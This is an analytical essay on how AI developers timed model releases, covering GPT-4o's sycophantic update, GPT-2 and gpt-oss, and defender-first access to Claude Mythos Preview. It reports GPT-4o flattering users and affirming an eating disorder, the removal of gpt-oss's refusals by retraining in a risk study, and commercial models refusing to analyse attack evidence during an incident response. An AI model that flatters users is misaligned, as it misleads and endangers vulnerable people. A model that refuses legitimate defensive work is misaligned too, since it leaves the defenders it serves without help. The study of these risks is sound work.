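OpenAI published two accounts of the failed update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the failure to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed. Willison (2025) found the first account thin but, in *2nd May 2025*, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

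OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI's system scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

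Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w,

which is true when w is above 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.35 to 0.45 would therefore make training reward flattery instead of honesty. The result is a mild case of misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend.

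OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch, including an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their behavior with that of other users.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users liked the update |
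| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on accounts from three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about the update's sycophancy. If so, OpenAI's managers overrode a specific objection rather than vague unease. In either case, they gave more weight to the A/B test, in which users preferred the new version and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call."

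The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations praising hunger. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

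The rollback removed only part of the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why more time alone would not have caught it

In the release-date formula, a fault that no test measures has a discovery rate b of zero, so more weeks of the same testing will not find it. A longer A/B test could even have done harm, because four times as many users would have halved the margin of error and made OpenAI more confident in launching an update that users liked for the wrong reason.

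A trial that followed the same people for months might have shown them growing tired of the praise or too dependent on the chatbot, but only if OpenAI had measured those things. Rare harms would still have been hard to detect. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and they might have given the flattering answers a thumbs-up.

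A delay would have been useful if OpenAI had spent it building a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. Users would have lost little by waiting, since they would have kept the March version for a few more weeks.

OpenAI's A/B test was a kind of staged release, but it didn't expose the faulty update because the first users to receive it gave it good ratings. A staged release would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file because the first computers to receive it would have crashed and stopped responding.

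### OpenAI's new launch rules

After the rollback OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.
- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who comment on them directly.
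- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

The rule on blocking launches matters most, because people at OpenAI had noticed the problem but the old process let good numbers outweigh their concerns. The rule still requires managers to act on an impression when the figures favor a launch, as OpenAI acted on test results when it shelved one of its Astra models in 2026.

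Commercial pressure makes that harder. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less flattering, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

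### The argument for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI models to the public early and learning from real use. Altman defended this policy two weeks before the April update. In remarks quoted in the Raines' complaint, he said that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low."

Supporters argue that some faults appear only in wide use, because a few hundred testers cannot imitate hundreds of millions of people. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him but favors keeping products in the laboratory until they are safe.

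They also argue that society adapts to AI through contact with it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare this to how better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer while people kept driving. If companies kept their models private for years, the public would first encounter AI when it was much more powerful, with no experience of its faults.

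The April update gives the first argument some support. Within two days, users exposed the model's flattery, which OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI also wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But a few expert testers had noticed something wrong before the release, so the problem did not appear only in wide use.

Emotional dependence was already a known problem. In 2020 OpenAI's staff had seen people become attached to Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

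Feedback from users was also much slower when the harm was private. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to the hospital and three who died. The chatbot may not have caused every crisis, and the April update cannot explain them all, since Adam Raine, for example, died two weeks before its release.

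OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that people were mocking publicly within days of releasing it, but was slower to replace a model that was reinforcing some users' delusions in private conversations. Its leaders had received strange emails from users in March 2025, when the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. GPT-5, which was less flattering, came out about five months later, in August.

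Society adapted to some extent. OpenAI began alerting parents when their children indicated plans to harm themselves, and a Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded stronger safeguards and testing from AI companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Their letter cited at least six deaths allegedly linked to chatbots, which means much of this adaptation came only after people had died.

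OpenAI could probably have learned about the flattery by releasing the update to far fewer people. If one user in 100,000 had complained publicly, a release to 1% of weekly users, or 5 million people, would have produced about 50 complaints. But OpenAI would have had to read those complaints as well as count the thumbs-up ratings. The argument for early release supports a limited release like this at least as well as an immediate release to everyone.

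Whether a delay is justified also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own servers, so it could replace the faulty version in about a day, although it could not undo the advice users had already received. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, people could have kept using the faulty version indefinitely.

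## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: delaying a release that cannot be undone

Unlike GPT-4o, the language models GPT-2 (2019) and gpt-oss (2025) are open-weight. OpenAI published their parameters, so it could not withdraw the models afterward. It held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months and gpt-oss for several weeks.

A rollback limits how long a fault can do harm. Suppose a fault costs the public $1 million a day. The loss is $5 million if the developer withdraws the model within five days, but $730 million if people use an open-weight copy for two years. A test with a 1% chance of catching the fault is worth $50,000 in the first case and $7.3 million in the second. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and most honest users will switch to it, but anyone who wants to exploit the fault can keep the old copy.

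Releasing the weights to a few users first also offers little protection, because any of them can pass on a copy. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

### GPT-2's staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a short opening for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training code and its data. The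 company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model but expected few to do so at first, which would give others time to discuss the dangers.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing successively larger versions of the model rather than gradually expanding the number of users. It could then look for misuse of each version before publishing a stronger one.

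| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys by Cornell University, one of four partners that studied the full model before its release. In another Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen some of the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize GPT-2's text after the model was retrained.

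OpenAI released the full model partly because its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than the August version's, which had been 0.65 points higher than its predecessor's. This is a sensible use of a staged release, but the score measures how convincing a single text is, and a propagandist may care more about producing a million passable texts cheaply.

OpenAI had less success with detection. In August it wrote that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but by November its own detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human-written articles, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones. About 84% of the flagged articles would therefore be human-written. OpenAI released the full model anyway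 on November 5, and published the detector with it.

By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse," only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and its evidence came mostly from the smaller versions because the public did not yet have the full one.

### How others copied GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided not to publish it, and explained in an *Addendum* that even a weak copy might save someone part of the cost of building a stronger one. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

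Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy that performed about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no earlier experience with language models and that the training would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The students also rebuilt the dataset that OpenAI had withheld. People were still downloading the rebuilt version almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

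OpenAI's delay therefore kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months, not nine. The cost of copying the model has since fallen by almost 99%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

### Two readings of the GPT-2 delay

Many language researchers thought from the start that the fear was misplaced. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described their reaction as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI found little misuse, which supports the critics, at least for this model.

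Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that the delay did harm (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). He argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying the text they produced, so withholding them slowed work on defenses more than it slowed replication. OpenAI had reduced this harm in May by publishing large samples of text from all four sizes of GPT-2, which let outsiders train detectors without the full model. But they could not use the samples to test what happened when someone retrained the model.

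Supporters valued the delay mainly as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said AI developers would need many historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and would have to create some themselves. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Several developers followed it. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their model, Grover, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

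OpenAI chose its own partners, which was a weakness because an outside tester may hesitate to criticize a company that controls its access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets a model early.

Clark, who later joined Anthropic, reconsidered the episode in a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. He still thought well-founded forecasts of AI's dangers eventually come true, but said people are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He called this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now.

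Both readings can be right. OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but the delay did little harm, since people could use the smaller versions in the meantime. But a precedent is useful only if companies follow it when the danger is real, and a false alarm may make the public less willing to believe the next warning.

### The two delays of gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model for nearly six years. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted wide attention with R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Sam Altman then wrote, in a Reddit discussion quoted by Willison, that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights.

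OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in June 2025. Altman first postponed it for a reason other than safety, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing," according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). In July, a few days before the new launch date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas," and gave no new date. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as Silicon UK reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, as saying "This one can't be deprecated."

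OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, about three weeks after the planned July launch date and at least five weeks after the original one. Safety may not fully explain even the second delay, since Aidan Clark also said the team wanted to be proud of the model "along every axis."

### Testing the worst version of a model

Developers often test whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests, but a malicious user can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing or to get better at a dangerous task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tested what gpt-oss could do after such retraining.

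OpenAI researchers played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They then compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High," the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

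The altered versions did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. In biology, they slightly outperformed the best open-weight models on some tests and roughly matched them on others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran further tests in which the altered model performed about as well as o3. Extra training barely helped in cybersecurity, where the model's failures came mostly from poor use of time and tools. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the danger from models that people could already download, and wrote that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

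This evidence is much more useful than a count of refusals, because it concerns the model that attackers might use. It is still uncertain, since a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss, and most of the tests measured harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. On the other hand, the researchers did not retrain the rival models, which could also have become more dangerous, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added.

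OpenAI had also reduced the biology content in the training data, but a comparison with a similar model suggested that this made little difference. The case for release therefore depended on the model's limited abilities rather than on safeguards that would survive an attack.

Wallace and colleagues point out that if developers compare each model only with those already available, small increases in dangerous capability can add up. Suppose every company accepts an open release that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Ten such releases could add 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit beyond which it will not publish a model, whatever its rivals have done.

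The comparison also goes out of date quickly. SecureBio did not test two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after it had finished its analysis.

### Whom a delay holds back

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this problem of substitutes. A company has an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders. It can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish them at once. People without access may find a substitute by building, buying or stealing a comparable model, or by downloading a rival's. The argument depends on three yearly rates:

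- λS is the substitution rate of sophisticated attackers. They take 1/λS years on average to get an adequate substitute.
- λD is the substitution rate of defenders without access.
- μ is the deployment rate of defenders with early access. They take 1/μ years on average to put protection in place.

If a group's substitution rate is λ, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's capability that an immediate release would add for that group, since otherwise it would already have a substitute. The main result is that releasing a model equally useful to both sides adds more for whichever side is slower to find substitutes. When attackers find substitutes faster than defenders (λS > λD), withholding the model gives attackers an advantage.

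Commey's illustrative starting rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders a 50% chance, so a release would help defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances would be 82% and 22%, and a release would help attackers nearly four times as much as defenders.

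Withholding a model can still be right when sophisticated attackers have substitutes, because petty criminals may be unable to get them, and an open release would give them the model's full capability. Published weights also cannot be recalled. In Commey's model, controlled access is better than open release if the loss from either problem is large enough, however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

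A head start for defenders has to meet a stricter test. Delay alone can postpone an attack, but defenders are ready for it only if they finish their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, given unlimited time. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side succeeds before the head start ends.

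In one of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λS = 4), and the head start lasts a year. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the term in brackets is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. Multiplying the two gives defenders an 11% chance of being ready in time. The table applies the same formula to other cases, using Commey's starting values for the faster defenders and slower attackers.

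| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Head start | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11.0% |
| 2 years | 3 months | unlimited | 11.1% |
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 1 year | 38% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 70% |

When attackers find substitutes quickly, a longer head start barely helps defenders, but working faster more than triples their chances. A company that delays a model to give defenders time should therefore put at least as much effort into helping them repair their systems as into choosing the release date.

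Nobody has measured these rates, so a company cannot use the model to decide whether to publish. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and the share for controlled access ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions varied.

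A company's own interests are also a poor guide to whether it should release a model's weights. It earns money from controlled access even if withholding the weights protects nobody, and it may gain from an open release that undercuts a rival while misuse harms other people.

### What rivals have released since

Open-weight models have continued to improve. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,800 times as many as GPT-2. It published the weights 11 days later. Commey also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

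These models can also be much cheaper to use. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long test of hacking skills cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

One company's restraint therefore gives defenders less time than it used to. Suppose attackers can download a substitute as soon as open models catch up, and defenders with early access take 4.8 months on average to finish, as in Commey's starting case. Between 71% and 88% of those defenders would finish in time if open models took six to ten months to catch up, but only 57% to 77% would if they took four to seven months. The real figures could be better or worse, because a model that matches another on tests may not replace it in an actual attack.

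An open release by a rival also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas in Commey's model they find substitutes independently. Such a release may help defenders who cannot use closed models. When AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyze the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The company's staff instead used GLM-5.2 on their own machines to work through more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. Such refusals are a drawback of relying on closed models, though one incident cannot show how often they happen.

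Keeping a model closed still matters most when it is well ahead of every open one. Even then, some attackers may steal it or build their own, and everyone else is likely to catch up within months. But running Kimi K3 takes a system with at least 64 specialized AI chips, according to Moonshot's guidance, so petty criminals may have to wait longer for a model they can afford to run. The developer of a closed model can also give it to defenders first, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and still be able to withdraw it.

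## Claude Mythos Preview and access for defenders first

By February 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic chose defender-first access (giving a model to people who repair security flaws before giving it to everyone) over a public release. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 because of harms it could only predict, but Anthropic already knew of thousands of flaws that attackers could have used.

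### From internal use to public release

Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems, according to its system card, a published account of the model's tests and risks. The company had never done this with earlier models. In later tests, the model found and exploited zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's developers, in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned that the model could combine steps into complete attacks.

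Anthropic restricted access to the model largely because of its hacking skills. The company's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model, and Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe was still low.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | About 50 outside organizations, some of which had started weeks earlier |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries |
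| June 9 | The public, through a related model with safeguards, Claude Fable 5 |
| June 12 | No customers: Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | Some US organizations regained Mythos 5 |
| July 1 | The public regained Fable 5 |

Anthropic called the April launch Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.

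The public never received Mythos Preview. Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, came out 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview and nine weeks after the Glasswing launch. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Defenders therefore kept an advantage after the public release, as long as the classifiers worked.

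Anthropic's confidence in those safeguards grew quickly. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards were probably nearly finished by June 2, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, and internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. Still, the public had little evidence of what changed that week.

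### What the UK tests showed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

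The model got stuck in a second simulation, of an industrial control system. AISI reported that a later version completed both simulations and finished the network attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The journalist Tom Quinn took this to mean that it was still unclear how dangerous the model was. But AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks on its own once it had access to them, and many hospitals, schools and small firms have weak defenses. That was a good reason for caution, even if large banks could have stopped the model.

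### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The best-known result of early access came from Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. In Mozilla's view, an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws, so the model's advantage was speed and cost.

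SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that the official list of security fixes for Firefox 150 has more than 40 entries, only three of which credit Claude. Many of the 271 flaws may therefore have been minor, although a browser maker can group many bugs into one entry.

Mozilla thinks that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws and that defenders can now find them all. If so, giving defenders a short head start could have a lasting benefit, because an attacker who gets the model later will find fewer flaws to exploit. But new code brings new flaws, and Mozilla warns that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand.

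Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed through years of testing. Mythos Preview found one that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, found that 91% were real, and confirmed 62% as serious. Repairs were much slower, and the projects' maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827.

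Volunteers maintain much of this software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a few months earlier, most AI-written bug reports were plausible but wrong, so maintainers wasted time checking them. Anthropic had each finding verified before reporting it, unless the maintainers asked for it sooner, but some still asked the company to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair. If that average covers only completed repairs, it is too low because it leaves out the slowest ones.

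Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. These may have been easier to fix than the 530, but the comparison suggests that having engineers ready to make repairs can matter more than having the strongest model. It also means that defenders outside Glasswing could still repair flaws using a public model.

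### A race between attacker and defender

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this kind of release as a game. The AI developer moves first by choosing how many weeks defenders will have the new model before attackers do. An attacker and a defender then race over each software flaw:

1. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it.
2. Users install the patch gradually. Landolt and colleagues assume that this takes nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days for repairing a known flaw.
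3. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker can then strike every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch.
4. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the flaw was.

Each player can attempt one step a week. Releasing a finished patch always succeeds, but the other steps succeed with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

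| Step | Weekly chance with Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Work out an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a weekly chance κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, an attacker who finds a flaw independently therefore needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

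to have a working exploit. The defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

to release a patch, and users need another nine weeks to install it. The next table applies the same sums to three release policies. The last column gives the time from the attacker's first working exploit until every user has the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch released | Weeks of exposure |
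|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 10.5 |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 12.1 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 7.5 |

Giving Mythos Preview to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it leaves users exposed for longer because the model improved most at writing exploits, which only attackers need. Users also still take nine weeks to install a patch, however quickly defenders write it. If only defenders have the model, they release the patch before attackers are ready, and many users have installed it by the time attacks begin.

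These averages leave out attacks based on the patch and the choices each side makes when there are several flaws. Landolt and colleagues solve the full game over 48 weeks. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 under an immediate public release to 0.27.

In the game, the developer also loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, where one unit is the harm from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. The 24-week head start prevents 3.48 units of harm against a loss of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, for a net gain of about 2.3. A longer head start would add little, since even a permanent one would prevent only about 3.75 units.

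Landolt and colleagues then varied the weekly chances at random 150 times, using a game with one flaw. Giving defenders a head start was the best policy in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview, with a median length of 12 weeks. For earlier models, the share ranged from 80% to 87%.

### Why 24 weeks is only a rough guide

The weekly chances are estimates that GPT-5.1, a language model, made from published test results. Landolt and colleagues had it play a panel of five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Because one model played all five, they could easily share the same mistakes, and the 95% reflects only the disagreement among them. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how quickly an attacker can write an exploit, all 150 draws are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

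The cost of delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on it, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited wait is the best policy. A 24-week wait would still be better than an immediate release unless the weekly cost nearly tripled, to about 0.145 units. But a developer would need dollar values for both the delay and the attacks to know whether its own costs were that high.

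The conclusion that a head start helps defenders is more believable than any exact figure for its length. A head start helps mainly because a patch protects people only after someone has tested it and users have installed it. The game even gives the defender an unrealistic advantage by letting it see the attacker's progress.

Anthropic's nine weeks are well short of 24 and at the low end of the range for one flaw. But the public received a version with safeguards, an option the game doesn't include. If Fable 5's classifiers stop most attackers, the defenders' head start will last as long as Mythos 5 stays restricted, but it will end early if attackers learn to bypass the classifiers.

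The game's outcome depends most on the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch. This fits the results of Glasswing, where finding flaws was easy and repairing them was slow. Faster installation would also help, because the attacker in the game gains nothing from studying patches when users install them within about two weeks.

### Who gained and who stayed exposed

Access gave some of Anthropic's partners a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their competitors without access had to use weaker models. Anthropic chose the participants, as OpenAI chose its research partners for GPT-2, and no outside body reviewed the choice. The company has suggested that an independent organization might eventually run such work.

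However, Anthropic had good reason to start with large firms. When Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone who uses their software benefits. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added to Glasswing in June could affect more than 100 million people. Giving the same number of places to randomly chosen businesses would have protected far fewer people.

That argument does not apply to a hospital that runs its own specialized software. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers to need the best security tools, but only about 200 organizations had access by June. The first group included few organizations from power, water or healthcare. The June expansion added these industries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing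 to 200 organizations*. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

People outside the program could even be worse off for a while. Attackers can study each patch for clues to the flaw it repairs, so releasing many patches at once endangers anyone slow to install them. Leaving the flaws unpatched would have been safe only if no attacker could find them, which was becoming less likely every month.

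A head start also ends when rivals catch up, whatever the first company does. AISI found that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a jump in hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's, and GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers have only the older model throughout the head start, so their 24 weeks was probably never achievable. In Commey's model, where attackers can find substitutes, an early lead is worth most when defenders work quickly. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and cited this as a reason to start at once. Mozilla needed only a few weeks to repair 271 flaws.

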